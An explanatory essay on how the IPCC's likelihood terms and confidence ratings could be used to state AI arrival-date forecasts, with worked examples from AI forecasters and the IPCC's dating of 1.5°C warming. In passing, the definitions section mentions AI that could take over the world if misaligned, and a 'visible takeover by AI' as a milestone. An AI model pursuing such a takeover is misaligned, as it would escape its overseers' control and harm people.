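# Using the IPCC's uncertainty language for AI arrival dates

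## What an AI arrival date is and why one year misstates it

An AI arrival date is the year in which AI first meets a stated milestone. The milestone may concern capability (what AI systems can do) or effect (what they have changed in the world). Companies, academics, forecasting groups and prediction websites publish estimates that differ by decades. These dates matter to governments because a plan for schools, power stations or safety law would look very different if the milestone were two years away rather than forty.

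Suppose a minister asks a forecaster when advanced AI will arrive. The forecaster can name a year, give a range with probabilities, describe several futures without probabilities, or decline to answer. Another option is to borrow the language of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments. The IPCC qualifies its findings with likelihood terms, which stand for probability ranges ("likely" means 66 to 100%), and with confidence ratings, from very low to very high, which express how well the evidence and expert agreement support a finding. The forecaster could then tell the minister that a defined milestone is, for example, "likely" before a given year, with "low confidence", and both phrases would have published meanings.

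### Arrival of what?

Any such sentence needs a milestone, and the field has too many. The best known is artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, defines it as systems that can do most economically valuable work, in many different fields, at least as well as people do. High-level machine intelligence, a milestone used in large surveys of AI researchers, is stricter. It requires that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour arrives only once employers have put such machines to work. Transformative AI is defined by its effects. The philosopher Toby Ord uses the term for AI that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and that could take over the world if it were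 misaligned, meaning that it pursued goals its makers did not intend.

The choice of milestone can change the date by decades. In one survey, the median answer was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues note that even for the same milestone, the framing of the question can move the answer by ten to fifteen years.

Some forecasters date narrower milestones. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members include former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, defines three. An AI is an Automated Coder if an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A Superhuman AI Researcher meets a similar test for research staff. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.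 People who talk about "timelines" may have other events in mind. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists several, including the first effects in the physical world, the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, and a visible takeover by AI. Two people who agree on when each of these events will happen can still give different years if they mean different events.

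Vague milestones also get harder to date as they come closer. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain. Hikers in the valley can see the cloud clearly and plan for it, but the haze thickens so gradually as they climb that they can't say at which step they entered it. The concept of AGI is still useful, though more so from a distance than up close. AI may already be close enough to AGI that the boundary is unclear. A February 2026 piece in *Nature* argued that current frontier systems qualify, and Ord, who sets the bar higher, accepts that this is debatable.

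AI's uneven abilities make this worse. In the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, from January 2026, Malcolm Murray, an author of the International AI Safety Report, attributed some longer forecasts to people realising how "jagged" AI performance is. Because some abilities run far ahead of others, AI will meet definitions of AGI that looked interchangeable in different years. If every ability rose together, AI would meet them all at about the same time and the wording would hardly matter. Part of the spread in any AGI forecast therefore comes from differences in what people mean by AGI, which better data on AI will not reduce.

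An obvious remedy is to define the milestone so that people can check whether it has been reached. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to restate the prediction more precisely so that events could prove it true or false. Ord sees a drawback in this. The date of a precise milestone, such as AI that could replace 99% of current fully remote jobs, depends heavily on the last few jobs, some of which people may keep for reasons of legal responsibility or personal relationships. Someone must then also forecast how that date relates to what the minister cares about, such as the deadline for making AI safe. But Ord's own milestone has the opposite fault, since people could argue for years over whether an AI "could" take over. For advice to governments, a checkable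 milestone seems the better default, because others can inspect the second forecast even though it takes extra work.

### One forecast in full

In 2026 Ord reported Kokotajlo's forecast of when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The forecast is a probability distribution, which spreads 100% of the probability over the possible years of arrival. Its curve rises steeply to a peak in 2028, then falls in a long tail over later years.

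The peak is the mode, the single most probable year. Readers can easily mistake it for the year by which arrival is more likely than not. Kokotajlo gave 2028 as the most probable year but put only a 27% chance on arrival by the end of it.

Let F(t) be the probability that the milestone arrives by the end of year t. Here F(2028) = 0.27. A percentile is the year in which F reaches a given value, so F reaches 0.10 at the 10th percentile and 0.50 at the 50th, which is also called the median. Kokotajlo's median was 2030, his 10th percentile 2027, and his 90th some time after 2050. His 80% interval, which runs from the 10th percentile to the 90th, covered roughly a quarter of a century and left one chance in five that the date fell outside it.

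Ord also divided the probability curve by US presidential term. Kokotajlo's figures implied a 28% chance that AI would arrive in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after, and 24% later. A government that prepared only for the most probable term would have a 65% chance of choosing the wrong one.

The long tail means that the median can move much later as years pass without the milestone. If the milestone has not arrived when the current term ends in January 2029, the first 28% of the probability is ruled out and 72% remains. Half of that is 36%, and the next term holds 35%, so the new median falls just after that term ends, in early 2033. Kokotajlo's median would have moved about three years later only because he had ruled out the years that had passed, but it would look like a retreat to anyone who had written down "2030".

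The outcome also couldn't show whether the curve was a good one, because arrival in 2029 and arrival in 2045 would both fit it. Observers can instead test calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Over many forecasts, a well-calibrated forecaster's 80% intervals should contain the true answer about 80% of the time. Testing this requires many forecasts whose outcomes are known, and Sarma and colleagues count the lack of such forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

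### How far the forecast has moved

Kokotajlo has since moved his forecast earlier. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) updates the forecasts for the Automated Coder, a lower bar than AI that matches top experts at nearly everything. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, with an 80% interval from January 2027 to April 2030.

The larger change came on 10 November. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In response, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, 2026) said that a Superhuman AI Researcher would likely arrive in 2027, and put the chance of a Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35 to 65%. Later that month, *AI researchers debate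 what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo gave a more than 50% chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion (a rapid run of AI improving AI) would yield systems more competent than any human expert. The forecast that Ord described gave 27% for roughly the same event by the same date. The median has therefore moved from 2030 to 2028 or earlier.

Some of that shift may come from a change in the question. Until August the group had not settled whether it was forecasting what would actually happen or what would happen if nobody slowed AI down. It then chose the second, and its forecasts now assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. The November figures also assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. This condition is easy to leave out in conversation, but a minister should hear it, because ministers are among the few people who could slow AI down.

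The November revision also revealed a kind of doubt that a single curve can't show. Lifland and colleagues estimated that METR's findings implied a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. They looked for what was wrong with the model but reached no firm conclusion. This condition is called deep uncertainty, in which experts do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model or the probabilities. A wide 80% interval can come from a model that everyone trusts, as with the roll of many dice, but under deep uncertainty experts dispute the interval itself.

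Forecasters disagree about these dates. Within the AI Futures Project, Eli Lifland's 80% interval for the Automated Coder in August ran from June 2027 to October 2070, ending forty years after Kokotajlo's interval for the same milestone. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR's evidence concerns the automation of AI research and has no bearing on the next step, from an automated researcher to AI that beats experts in every field. That step may depend on data from outside AI research that is slow to collect. Tadepalli adds that Anthropic probably gave its researchers more computing power for experiments as they became more productive, which could explain about as much of the acceleration as the AI's own help. Mowshowitz thinks a shift towards earlier dates is right but puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.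 Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, gives about a 20% chance to the event that Kokotajlo puts above 50%, and his median for full automation is 2040.

Tadepalli's first objection seems the strongest of these, because it does not depend on how good METR's measurements are. It also shows why a date must be stated with its milestone, because the same report can be strong evidence about one milestone and almost no evidence about another.

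### What a listener hears

Ord objects to single years because listeners misread them. When he wrote, Kokotajlo's median was four years away, and Ord argues that almost everyone who heard "four years" would take it to mean something like three to five. The forecaster may intend a median, with half the probability beyond it, but most people treat a named year as the moment when they may start complaining that the event has not happened. Kokotajlo's curve gave a 10% chance of arrival within one year and a 10% chance of a wait longer than twenty-five. Ord imagines a smart policymaker who hears this explained and concludes that the forecaster has no idea, because it could be next year or six presidential terms from now. Ord thinks this conclusion undersells the information in the curve but is still a much better summary than "four years".

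Ord offers this as an observation and reports no experiment to support it. Examples of people turning a probability into a date are easy to find, though. In one short notice, Patel gives Kokotajlo's figure as "higher than 50%" before 2029, then says that Kokotajlo "expects superintelligence next year". Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) explained in a note later added to *AI 2027*, the best-known scenario of early arrival, that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

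A single probability distribution can truthfully be summarised by several different years. For the forecast that Ord reported, a speaker could pick 2027 (it might come this soon), 2028 (the most probable year) or 2030 (as likely before as after). Ord suspects that this explains a good deal of apparent disagreement. People who stress that the world could change within a few years are weighing the stakes of an early arrival, while those who say that ten to twenty years is more probable are reporting where most of the probability lies. Both statements are true of his own distribution for transformative AI, which has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from three to a hundred years away.

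Ord's remedy is to hold broad timelines, neither short nor long, because well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to be nearly sure that the others are wrong, and because many of them, including those known for confidence, already hold wide distributions. He suggests that simply mixing several experts' distributions would be a reasonable start. If Kokotajlo and Erdil are given equal weight, the November figures give at least a 35% chance of AI beyond any human expert before 2029. Neither of them holds that number, but a minister could defend using it.

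The first reason is weaker for a specialist. Someone who has studied the opposing arguments and found them weak has little reason to compromise, and a forecaster who always compromised would add no information to the pool of forecasts. But a minister has no independent way to tell which expert has read the evidence correctly, so the case for using a wide range is strong.

A wide range of plausible dates does not justify picking a favourite from within it. Ord compares this to a mayor who learns that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year, and who carries on as if it won't because experts find that outcome credible too. Waiting for the uncertainty to resolve is no better, since it will probably last until AI's arrival is close. Mowshowitz, whose own dates are much earlier than Ord's, reaches nearly the same conclusion, that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows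 or if it fails when nothing happens in 2027.

Forecasters still need something short to say. When asked for a version that people who don't know statistics could follow, Ord proposed saying that leading forecasters "can't rule out" arrival before 2030 and think it will "probably" come before 2040. This is short and still conveys a range of possible dates. But one listener may take "can't rule out" to mean 2% and another 30%, and "probably" could mean anything from 51% to 95%.

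## How the IPCC scheme works

Listeners have to guess what probability a speaker means by "can't rule out" or "probably". The IPCC had the same problem among its own authors. Hundreds of scientists write each assessment, in three working groups. Working Group I assesses the physical science of climate, Working Group II the effects of climate change and how people can adapt to them, and Working Group III how to cut emissions. An atmospheric physicist and an economist may mean different things by "likely", and translation can change the meaning again. The IPCC therefore gives its authors a list of defined terms and rules for choosing among them.

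### How the rules developed

Richard Moss and Stephen Schneider wrote the first guidance in 2000, for the Third Assessment. They offered authors a numerical confidence scale and a set of terms for the state of the evidence. The working groups applied this guidance differently, so the IPCC issued new guidance for the Fourth Assessment, published in 2007. The new guidance (IPCC 2005) gave authors three scales. The first described how much evidence there was and how far experts agreed about it. The confidence scale gave the chance that a statement was correct, with "high confidence" meaning about 8 in 10 and "low confidence" about 2 in 10. The likelihood scale gave the probability of a well-defined outcome.

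According to the IPCC's *Annex A*, which compares the old guidance with its replacement, Working Group III used only the scale for evidence and agreement, Working Group II mixed confidence with likelihood, and Working Group I relied mainly on likelihood. The IPCC (2010) admitted to its member governments that the distinction between the scales had been unclear and that readers had been confused. An author who gave an event a 20% chance could call it "unlikely" or predict it with "low confidence", and few readers who saw the two phrases in different volumes would have guessed that they meant the same thing.

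The InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, reviewed the IPCC's procedures in 2010 and made six recommendations on uncertainty. It wanted all three working groups to rate the state of the evidence and explain how they reached each rating. It said they should give probabilities only for well-defined outcomes with sufficient evidence, and should stop using the confidence scale to put subjective probabilities on ill-defined outcomes. The council also asked for numbers beside the likelihood terms, and for formal expert elicitation (a set procedure for drawing probabilities from experts) where practical. A team following the advice on well-defined outcomes would have to define "AGI" before giving it a probability.

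In the four-page *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) set out the scheme that the IPCC still uses. They met in July 2010, before the council's review appeared, and finished the note in November. Its biggest change was to remove the numbers from the confidence scale. Under the 2005 guidance, a finding with low confidence was probably wrong. Since 2010, "low confidence" has meant that the evidence and agreement behind a finding are weak, without implying any odds. Authors need only consider expert elicitation "when appropriate", which is a weaker requirement than the council advised.

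The IPCC kept the note for the Sixth Assessment, published between 2021 and 2023, and appears to be keeping it for the Seventh, which authors are writing now. The IPCC's *Background material* (2026), a briefing for a February workshop that the IPCC has not formally endorsed, cites the 2010 note as the basis for confidence ratings. The workshop's aims, listed in the IPCC's *Proposals for Expert Meetings and Workshops for the Seventh Assessment Cycle* (2025), included finding out how systematic reviews could strengthen uncertainty assessments. Miersch, Lamb and colleagues, including Mastrandrea, argue in *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation* (2026) that confidence ratings often rest on expert judgment rather than on a process others could repeat, and they recommend an updated framework for evidence about how well climate policies have worked.

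The IPCC does not appear to have adopted this or any other revision, and one would now come late in the Seventh Assessment. Uncertainty language was not among the twelve cross-cutting topics that the IPCC (2025) listed from the meeting that planned the assessment. Outside experts could review Working Group I's first draft until 2 October, according to the IPCC (2026), and its authors met in Tanzania in November to work through the comments. *IPCC Lead Author Meeting 3* (Davies, 2026) reports more than 4,000 comments on one chapter alone. In early December, governments approved a budget for 2027 but again put off agreeing when the reports will come out, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026).

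### The likelihood terms

The 2010 note has seven standard likelihood terms. Authors may also use three more, marked here with an asterisk, which the Fourth Assessment used in a few places.

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely* | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not* | more than 50%, up to 100% |
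| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely* | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so an outcome with a probability of 97% is more likely than not, likely, very likely and extremely likely. "Likely" therefore covers any probability from about 66% to 100%. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors to choose the wording that conveys the most information, so a team that believed in 97% should write "extremely likely". A reader may reasonably infer from "likely" alone that the team could not defend 90%, but the definition does not guarantee it.

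The overlap between terms matters more for AI at the bottom of the scale. The forecast that Ord described gave a 27% chance of top-expert AI by the end of 2028, which is "unlikely" in IPCC terms. The same term covers a 2% chance, although a government might well write emergency legislation for a 27% chance and do nothing about a 2% chance. A careful author would describe 2% as "very unlikely" or "extremely unlikely", but the scale has no term narrower than "unlikely" for 27%.

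Where there is enough information, Mastrandrea and colleagues' note prefers that authors publish the full probability distribution, or a range such as 90–95%, without the likelihood terms. People who discuss the scheme as an alternative to numbers tend to miss this. A forecaster who published a full distribution of arrival dates would be following the IPCC's preferred practice, provided there was enough information to support it. Under the note, authors also may not write "about as likely as not" when they mean that they don't know, because the phrase asserts a probability between 33% and 66%.

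A likelihood term can describe a range of values as well as an event. A "likely range" has at least a 66% probability of containing the true value, and a "very likely range" has at least a 90% probability. In the Sixth Assessment, likely ranges usually ran from the 17th to the 83rd percentile and very likely ranges from the 5th to the 95th. The 80% interval common in AI forecasting is wide enough to count as a likely range but too narrow to count as a very likely one.

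Such ranges need not be symmetrical. In the Fourth Assessment, Working Group I judged that future warming under a given emissions scenario was likely to fall between 40% below and 60% above the average of its main climate models. The range extended further above the average because feedbacks in the carbon cycle could add to the warming. Ranges for AI arrival dates need to extend further on the late side, as in Kokotajlo's forecast.

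### The confidence ratings

A confidence rating starts from two judgments. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency, and they rate agreement as low, medium or high. This refers to agreement across the whole scientific community, so a team that is unanimous about a disputed question must still report the dispute. Consistent evidence does not guarantee agreement, because ten weak studies can reach the same conclusion without persuading other scientists.

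The judgments of evidence and agreement form a grid of nine cells. Mastrandrea and colleagues call the ratings in each cell, such as "limited evidence, low agreement", summary terms. The cell determines what authors may add to these terms.

| | Limited evidence | Medium evidence | Robust evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High agreement** | Confidence or probability, if possible | Confidence or probability, if possible | Confidence or probability |
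| **Medium agreement** | No separate rule | No separate rule | Confidence or probability, if possible |
| **Low agreement** | Summary terms only | No separate rule | Confidence or probability, if possible |

For the three cells without a rule of their own, the natural reading is that authors should assign a confidence rating if they can and use the summary terms if they can't. Confidence rises towards the top right corner, but no formula converts a cell into a rating, and the note explicitly allows different ratings for the same combination of evidence and agreement. Some freedom is unavoidable because there is no way to add a satellite record to a theoretical argument, but it also means that two competent teams could rate the same literature differently.

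AI arrival dates would start in the bottom row, for low agreement, because even Kokotajlo and Lifland, who share a model, put the late ends of their ranges decades apart. The evidence rating would depend on the milestone. A team might rate the evidence on an automated researcher "medium", but there is less evidence on AI that outperforms experts in every field.

### From evidence to a published sentence

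An author team first decides which questions call for a description of competing views and which need one collective finding. It agrees on a fair way to run these discussions before any contentious case comes up. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on a view, become overconfident in it, and anchor on figures from earlier reports. They suggest that each author write down a private estimate of the uncertainty before the group discussion. This would probably be harder for AI forecasters, because they read one another's dates all year.

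The authors then look for every plausible source of uncertainty in the literature. They should take particular care over structural uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the model itself is right, because experts tend to underestimate it. The AI Futures Project had this problem in November, when METR's findings were not what its model had predicted.

Next the team rates the evidence and agreement, decides whether these support a confidence rating, and then decides whether it can give a probability. The probability comes last because its value depends on the earlier steps. Most AI forecasts give the date first, and readers have to search for how much evidence supports it.

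The scheme also covers wording. People react more badly to a 10% chance of dying than to a 90% chance of surviving, so authors should consider giving both figures. A forecaster could likewise write that a milestone has a 30% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 70% chance of arriving later or never. If one finding depends on another, authors should rate the two separately. When the evidence is overwhelming, they may state a finding as fact, without qualifiers, as Working Group I did in the Fourth Assessment when it called the warming of the climate system "unequivocal".

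Every key finding also needs what the IPCC calls a traceable account, a passage in the chapter that describes the evidence and the degree of agreement, the assumptions, and how the authors reconciled different lines of evidence. A reader who doubts the word "likely" in a summary can turn to this passage to see where it came from. This part of the scheme would transfer to AI most easily, because it works equally well whether forecasters use likelihood terms, percentages or no probabilities.

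According to the IPCC, outside experts then review the first full draft, and experts and governments review the second. Authors must answer every comment, and the IPCC later publishes the comments with the replies. Finally, the 195 member governments approve the Summary for Policymakers line by line. The ratings are the authors' own judgments, but negotiation also shapes the summary's wording.

### What authors may say when confidence is low

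The first example of calibrated language above, a milestone that is "likely" before a given year, with "low confidence", would be hard to justify under the IPCC's 2010 note. The note's rules for reporting a quantity cover six cases, which differ in how much the author team knows about the quantity.

| What the team knows | What it reports |
|---|---|
| A. The quantity is ambiguous, or its causes are poorly understood or can't be measured | Summary terms only, with no confidence rating |
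| B. The direction of change but not its size | Confidence if possible, otherwise summary terms |
| C. The order of magnitude | Confidence if possible, otherwise summary terms |
| D. A range | A likelihood term or probability for the range if possible, otherwise confidence alone |
| E. The probability of an event or outcome | A likelihood term or probability; confidence should be high or very high |
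| F. A full probability distribution | The curve or its percentiles; confidence should be high or very high |

"Likely before 2035" gives the probability of an event, so it belongs in case E, which calls for high confidence. In its reply to the InterAcademy Council, the IPCC reads this strictly and says authors should assign a probability only when confidence is high or very high. Under the note itself, authors may omit the confidence rating beside a probability if the rating is high or very high, which suggests that lower ratings can also appear there. The usual understanding is that a team may give a probability at lower confidence when this tells readers more, as long as it prints the rating next to it. "Likely, with low confidence" is thus an exception that authors must justify. There is a separate dispute over whether the combination makes sense at all.

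Case D is more permissive because it sets no minimum level of confidence. A panel with medium confidence could write that a milestone will likely arrive between 2028 and 2060 and stay within the rules. For dates, though, D and E barely differ. "Arrives by 2040" is itself a range, from today to 2040, and it is hard to see why it should need better evidence than a range that starts in 2028. The note was written with quantities such as temperature and rainfall in mind, and its rules fit arrival dates less neatly.

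An AI forecast could rely on expert opinion under the IPCC scheme. Mastrandrea and colleagues accept expert elicitation as a basis for likelihood terms and a formal survey of experts as a basis for a full probability distribution, so a survey of AI researchers could supply the numbers. The forecasters would still have to decide whether they had high confidence in the researchers' answers, and few could defend a high-confidence rating on present evidence.

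If the team can't give a probability, it may still publish a finding with low or very low confidence, but it should reserve these ratings for "areas of major concern" and explain carefully why it is presenting the finding. The arrival of AI that outperforms all human experts would surely qualify. The team must not use the rating in place of a probability, because "low confidence that AGI will arrive by 2030" describes the evidence and leaves open how likely AGI is by then. If evidence is limited and agreement low, the team reports only that. An ambiguous milestone, such as "AGI", falls under case A, so the team can describe what drives progress and which signs to watch, but can't rate its confidence in a date.

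These rules are frustrating for a minister, who may get no probability on the questions where the stakes are highest. The note partly recognises this and, because risk depends on consequences as well as probability, encourages teams to report on improbable outcomes with large or irreversible effects, using numbers where possible and a description where not. Someone who read case E strictly could treat the same AI forecast quite differently from someone who followed this advice.

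### A climate arrival date: 1.5°C

The IPCC has used its uncertainty language to date a milestone. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments undertook to pursue efforts to limit global warming to 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels. The IPCC's 2018 special report stated with high confidence that warming was likely to reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at its current rate. This statement contains a milestone, a range of dates, a likelihood term, a confidence rating and a condition.

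In 2021 Working Group I returned to the question in the Sixth Assessment and defined the crossing as the midpoint of the first 20-year period in which average global surface temperature is more than 1.5°C above the average for 1850–1900. The year 2024 was warmer than that, but a single year is not enough to establish the crossing. The crossing can be confirmed only about ten years after the midpoint, when the 20-year average is complete.

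The authors then gave a separate likelihood for each of five emissions scenarios. The term applies to the world crossing 1.5°C in the near term, which they defined as 2021 to 2040. (For the lowest scenario they wrote of reaching 1.5°C, and for the others of exceeding it.)

| Emissions scenario | What happens to carbon dioxide emissions | Crossing 1.5°C in 2021–2040 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
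| Very low | Fall to net zero around 2050 | More likely than not | more than 50% |
| Low | Fall to net zero after 2050 | More likely than not | more than 50% |
| Intermediate | Stay near current levels until mid-century | Likely | at least 66% |
| High | Roughly double by 2100 | Likely | at least 66% |
| Very high | Roughly double by 2050 | Very likely | at least 90% |

These terms appear without a confidence rating, so under the 2010 rules a reader may take confidence to be high or very high. Physics and more than a century of temperature records support that rating. The main thing the IPCC could not predict was how much people would choose to emit, so it used scenarios for emissions instead of forecasting them.

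They gave the scenarios no probabilities, a choice that some critics dispute. A reader who wants one overall figure must therefore supply the missing weights. If w₁ to w₅ are the probabilities of the five scenarios and p₁ to p₅ the chances of crossing 1.5°C under each, the overall chance is

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + w₄p₄ + w₅p₅.

The IPCC published ranges for the p's but nothing for the w's. Here, P must still be above 50% however a reader divides the probability among the five scenarios, because every p is above 50% and the weights add up to 1. An early crossing was therefore more likely than not, even for a reader who fully expected governments to cut emissions sharply.

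That worked only because all five terms fell on the same side of 50%. Suppose an AI panel judged a milestone "very likely" by 2035 if governments leave AI developers alone and "unlikely" if they impose a long pause. The overall chance could be almost anything from 0 to 100%, depending on how probable a pause is. Ministers would learn something useful about the effect of their choices, but not when to expect the milestone.

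The date also moved between the two reports, as AI dates do. In most scenarios, the central estimate in 2021 was the early 2030s, about ten years before the midpoint of the 2018 range. The 2021 report attributed roughly half of the difference to a higher estimate of how much the world had already warmed, and most of the rest to scenarios in which near-term warming ran faster than the "current rate" assumed in 2018. Because both reports stated their milestone and their conditions, readers could separate a correction to the starting point from a change in the expected pace. Outsiders can't separate the causes of the AI Futures Project's shift in 2026 as clearly.

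## Whether likelihood and confidence fit together

A forecaster who writes that a milestone will "likely" arrive by 2035 already expresses some doubt, because the term allows up to a one-in-three chance that it won't. If the forecaster adds "low confidence", readers must decide how to interpret the second expression of doubt. They could lower the probability, discard the forecast, or keep the probability but trust it less.

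The usual defence of using both scales is that they measure different things. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* classes likelihood as direct uncertainty, which concerns the fact itself, and confidence as indirect uncertainty, which concerns the underlying evidence. Climate sensitivity, the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide, shows why someone might want both. The IPCC put it between 1.5 and 4.5°C in 1990 and gave the same range in 2013. The range alone would suggest that scientists had learned nothing in those 23 years, but a confidence rating can show that the evidence had grown.

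Some scientists also use the difference between likelihood and confidence to decide what to plan for. In *Responses to Community Comments*, an exchange about sea-level projections, one group was comfortable planning for improbable processes that are reasonably well understood, but objected to planning for poorly understood ones. Lipscomb (2025) proposes that a claim should guide near-term adaptation only if it passes a confidence threshold. A government that applied such a threshold to AI would have very few forecasts left to plan with. It therefore matters whether a low confidence rating is a reason to ignore a forecast or to prepare for a wider range of outcomes.

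Several critics doubt that the IPCC has explained how the scales combine. In *Treatment of uncertainties in the IPCC*, Jebeile and Drouet (2014) described the methods behind them as "distinct and conflicting" and asked whether using both was rational. The risk researchers Terje Aven and Ortwin Renn objected in 2015 that the IPCC had not explained what its probabilities mean. In 2017 the philosopher Nicolas Wüthrich argued that the scheme has serious conceptual problems even when read charitably, and he traced them to untenable assumptions about how authors can combine evidence. The philosopher Eric Winsberg warned in 2018 against reading the likelihood terms as objective chances, like the chance that a fair die lands on six. According to Harris in *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework*, Winsberg thinks such chances often play little or no part in climate science. They probably play an even smaller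 part in AI arrival dates, which depend on things forecasters don't know and on decisions people have yet to make.

### What kind of probability the IPCC reports

Statisticians use "probability" in two main senses. In classical statistics, it is a long-run frequency. A method for producing 90% confidence intervals (unrelated to the IPCC's confidence ratings) will capture the true value in 90% of cases if its assumptions hold, so the 90% describes the method. In Bayesian statistics, a probability is a credence, or degree of belief, which a person revises as evidence comes in. A 90% credence that a value lies in some range is a claim about that value.

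Dethier (2023), in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, shows that the IPCC uses the same likelihood terms for classical and Bayesian results. In 2013 it reported that greenhouse gases had "likely" caused between 0.5 and 1.3°C of warming from 1951 to 2010, a range it took from two classical studies. Its range for climate sensitivity in the same volume came from Bayesian studies. In the Sixth Assessment, the IPCC combined both kinds of result in a single estimate of how much warming people had caused by 2010–2019. It used three studies, with ranges of 0.89–1.17°C, 0.92–1.30°C and 0.94–1.22°C. The first is Bayesian and the second classical. The IPCC chose the narrowest range, in tenths of a degree, that covered all three, and called the result, 0.8–1.3°C, "likely", although that probability is neither a frequency nor anyone's degree of belief.

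Dethier concludes that IPCC likelihoods are "thin" scores. Each is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how compatible a hypothesis is with the evidence, according to the best method the IPCC authors could find. The confidence rating expresses how much they trust that method. On this account, "likely, with low confidence" is coherent. It means that the best available method gives the outcome a score of at least 66%, but the authors have little trust in that method.

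Dethier also offers a principled way to choose between the scales. If authors know that including something their method left out would weaken the finding, they should lower the likelihood. This is why the greenhouse gas estimate was rated "likely" rather than "very likely", which the two studies implied. If authors can't tell whether the omission weakens or strengthens the finding, they should keep the likelihood and lower the confidence rating. An AI forecaster who knows that a benchmark overstates what AI systems can do should therefore give early arrival a lower probability. One who suspects that the forecasting model is missing something, but can't say whether it would make the date earlier or later, should keep the probability and report less confidence in it.

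The thin reading saves the scheme but makes its likelihoods harder to use in decisions. A minister can multiply a credence by the size of a loss to get an expected loss, but can't safely do this with a compatibility score. Dethier warns against using these scores in a decision table without extreme care. A panel that pooled a statistical trend in AI capabilities with a survey of researchers' beliefs would have the same problem. The panel could avoid this by asking its own members what they believe after reading everything. Dethier mentions a similar option for the IPCC, though it would turn an organisation that summarises research into one that judges it.

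### Ranges inside ranges

The most developed attempt to combine the two scales is *Climate Change Assessments* (2017), by the philosophers and decision theorists Bradley, Helgeson and Hill. The paper starts from Karl Popper's puzzle about two coins. You know nothing about the first, but you have seen the second land heads in about half of 1,000 tosses. Asked for a single probability of heads on the next toss, you will probably say one half for both, although you have far better evidence for the second coin. An average of expert opinions can hide a similar difference. It is 50% whether all the experts say 50% or half say 0% and half say 100%.

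One response is imprecise probability, which replaces the single number with the set of probability distributions that the evidence permits. The reported range runs from the lowest to the highest probability of the event across that set. The range would stay close to 50% for the familiar coin but could run from 0 to 100% for the unfamiliar one.

That raises the question of how many distributions to let in. If authors admit everything that the evidence doesn't strictly contradict, the range becomes useless, and if they admit only their favourites it becomes overconfident. Bradley and colleagues avoid choosing one cut-off by using several sets, each inside the next:

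L₀ ⊂ L₁ ⊂ L₂ ⊂ …

L₀ contains the distributions that the authors find most plausible. L₁ adds some that they find less plausible, L₂ adds more, and so on. The authors have more confidence in each larger set because it leaves out fewer distributions. A likelihood statement gets a given confidence rating if it holds under every distribution in the matching set. Authors can therefore raise their confidence without new research by making a vaguer claim, just as anyone can be surer that a stranger is between 20 and 70 than between 35 and 45.

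Nested sets resolve an apparent contradiction in the IPCC's 2013 findings. The IPCC had high confidence that climate sensitivity was "likely" between 1.5 and 4.5°C. That leaves at most a 34% chance of a value outside the range, so a reader can infer with high confidence that the chance of a value above 6°C is no more than 34%. But the IPCC also gave values above 6°C less than a 10% chance, with only medium confidence. If each outcome could have only one confidence rating, it would be unclear whether the rating for values above 6°C was medium or high. With nested sets, both statements can stand, because the more precise claim has the lower confidence rating.

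"Likely, with low confidence" also gets a clear meaning, which is that every distribution in a small inner set gives a probability of at least 66%. At higher confidence, the range of probabilities is wider and may extend well below 50%. The phrase doesn't indicate how far the range extends, so a reader who has only those words is missing the more useful part of the forecast.

The IPCC doesn't always use "confidence" in this way. In the Sixth Assessment, the low-confidence range for sea level is wider than the medium-confidence one and reaches higher, because it includes changes in the ice sheets that scientists understand poorly. The IPCC was rating how well scientists understand the processes, while Bradley and colleagues would rate the statement about probability. An AI panel would have to tell readers which of the two it was rating.

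### An invented forecast at two levels of confidence

Suppose a panel forecasts that a defined milestone has a 30 to 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, with medium confidence, and a 10 to 70% chance, with high confidence. No single IPCC likelihood term covers either range. Even 30 to 50% falls partly under "unlikely" and partly under "about as likely as not", so the panel would have to print the numbers.

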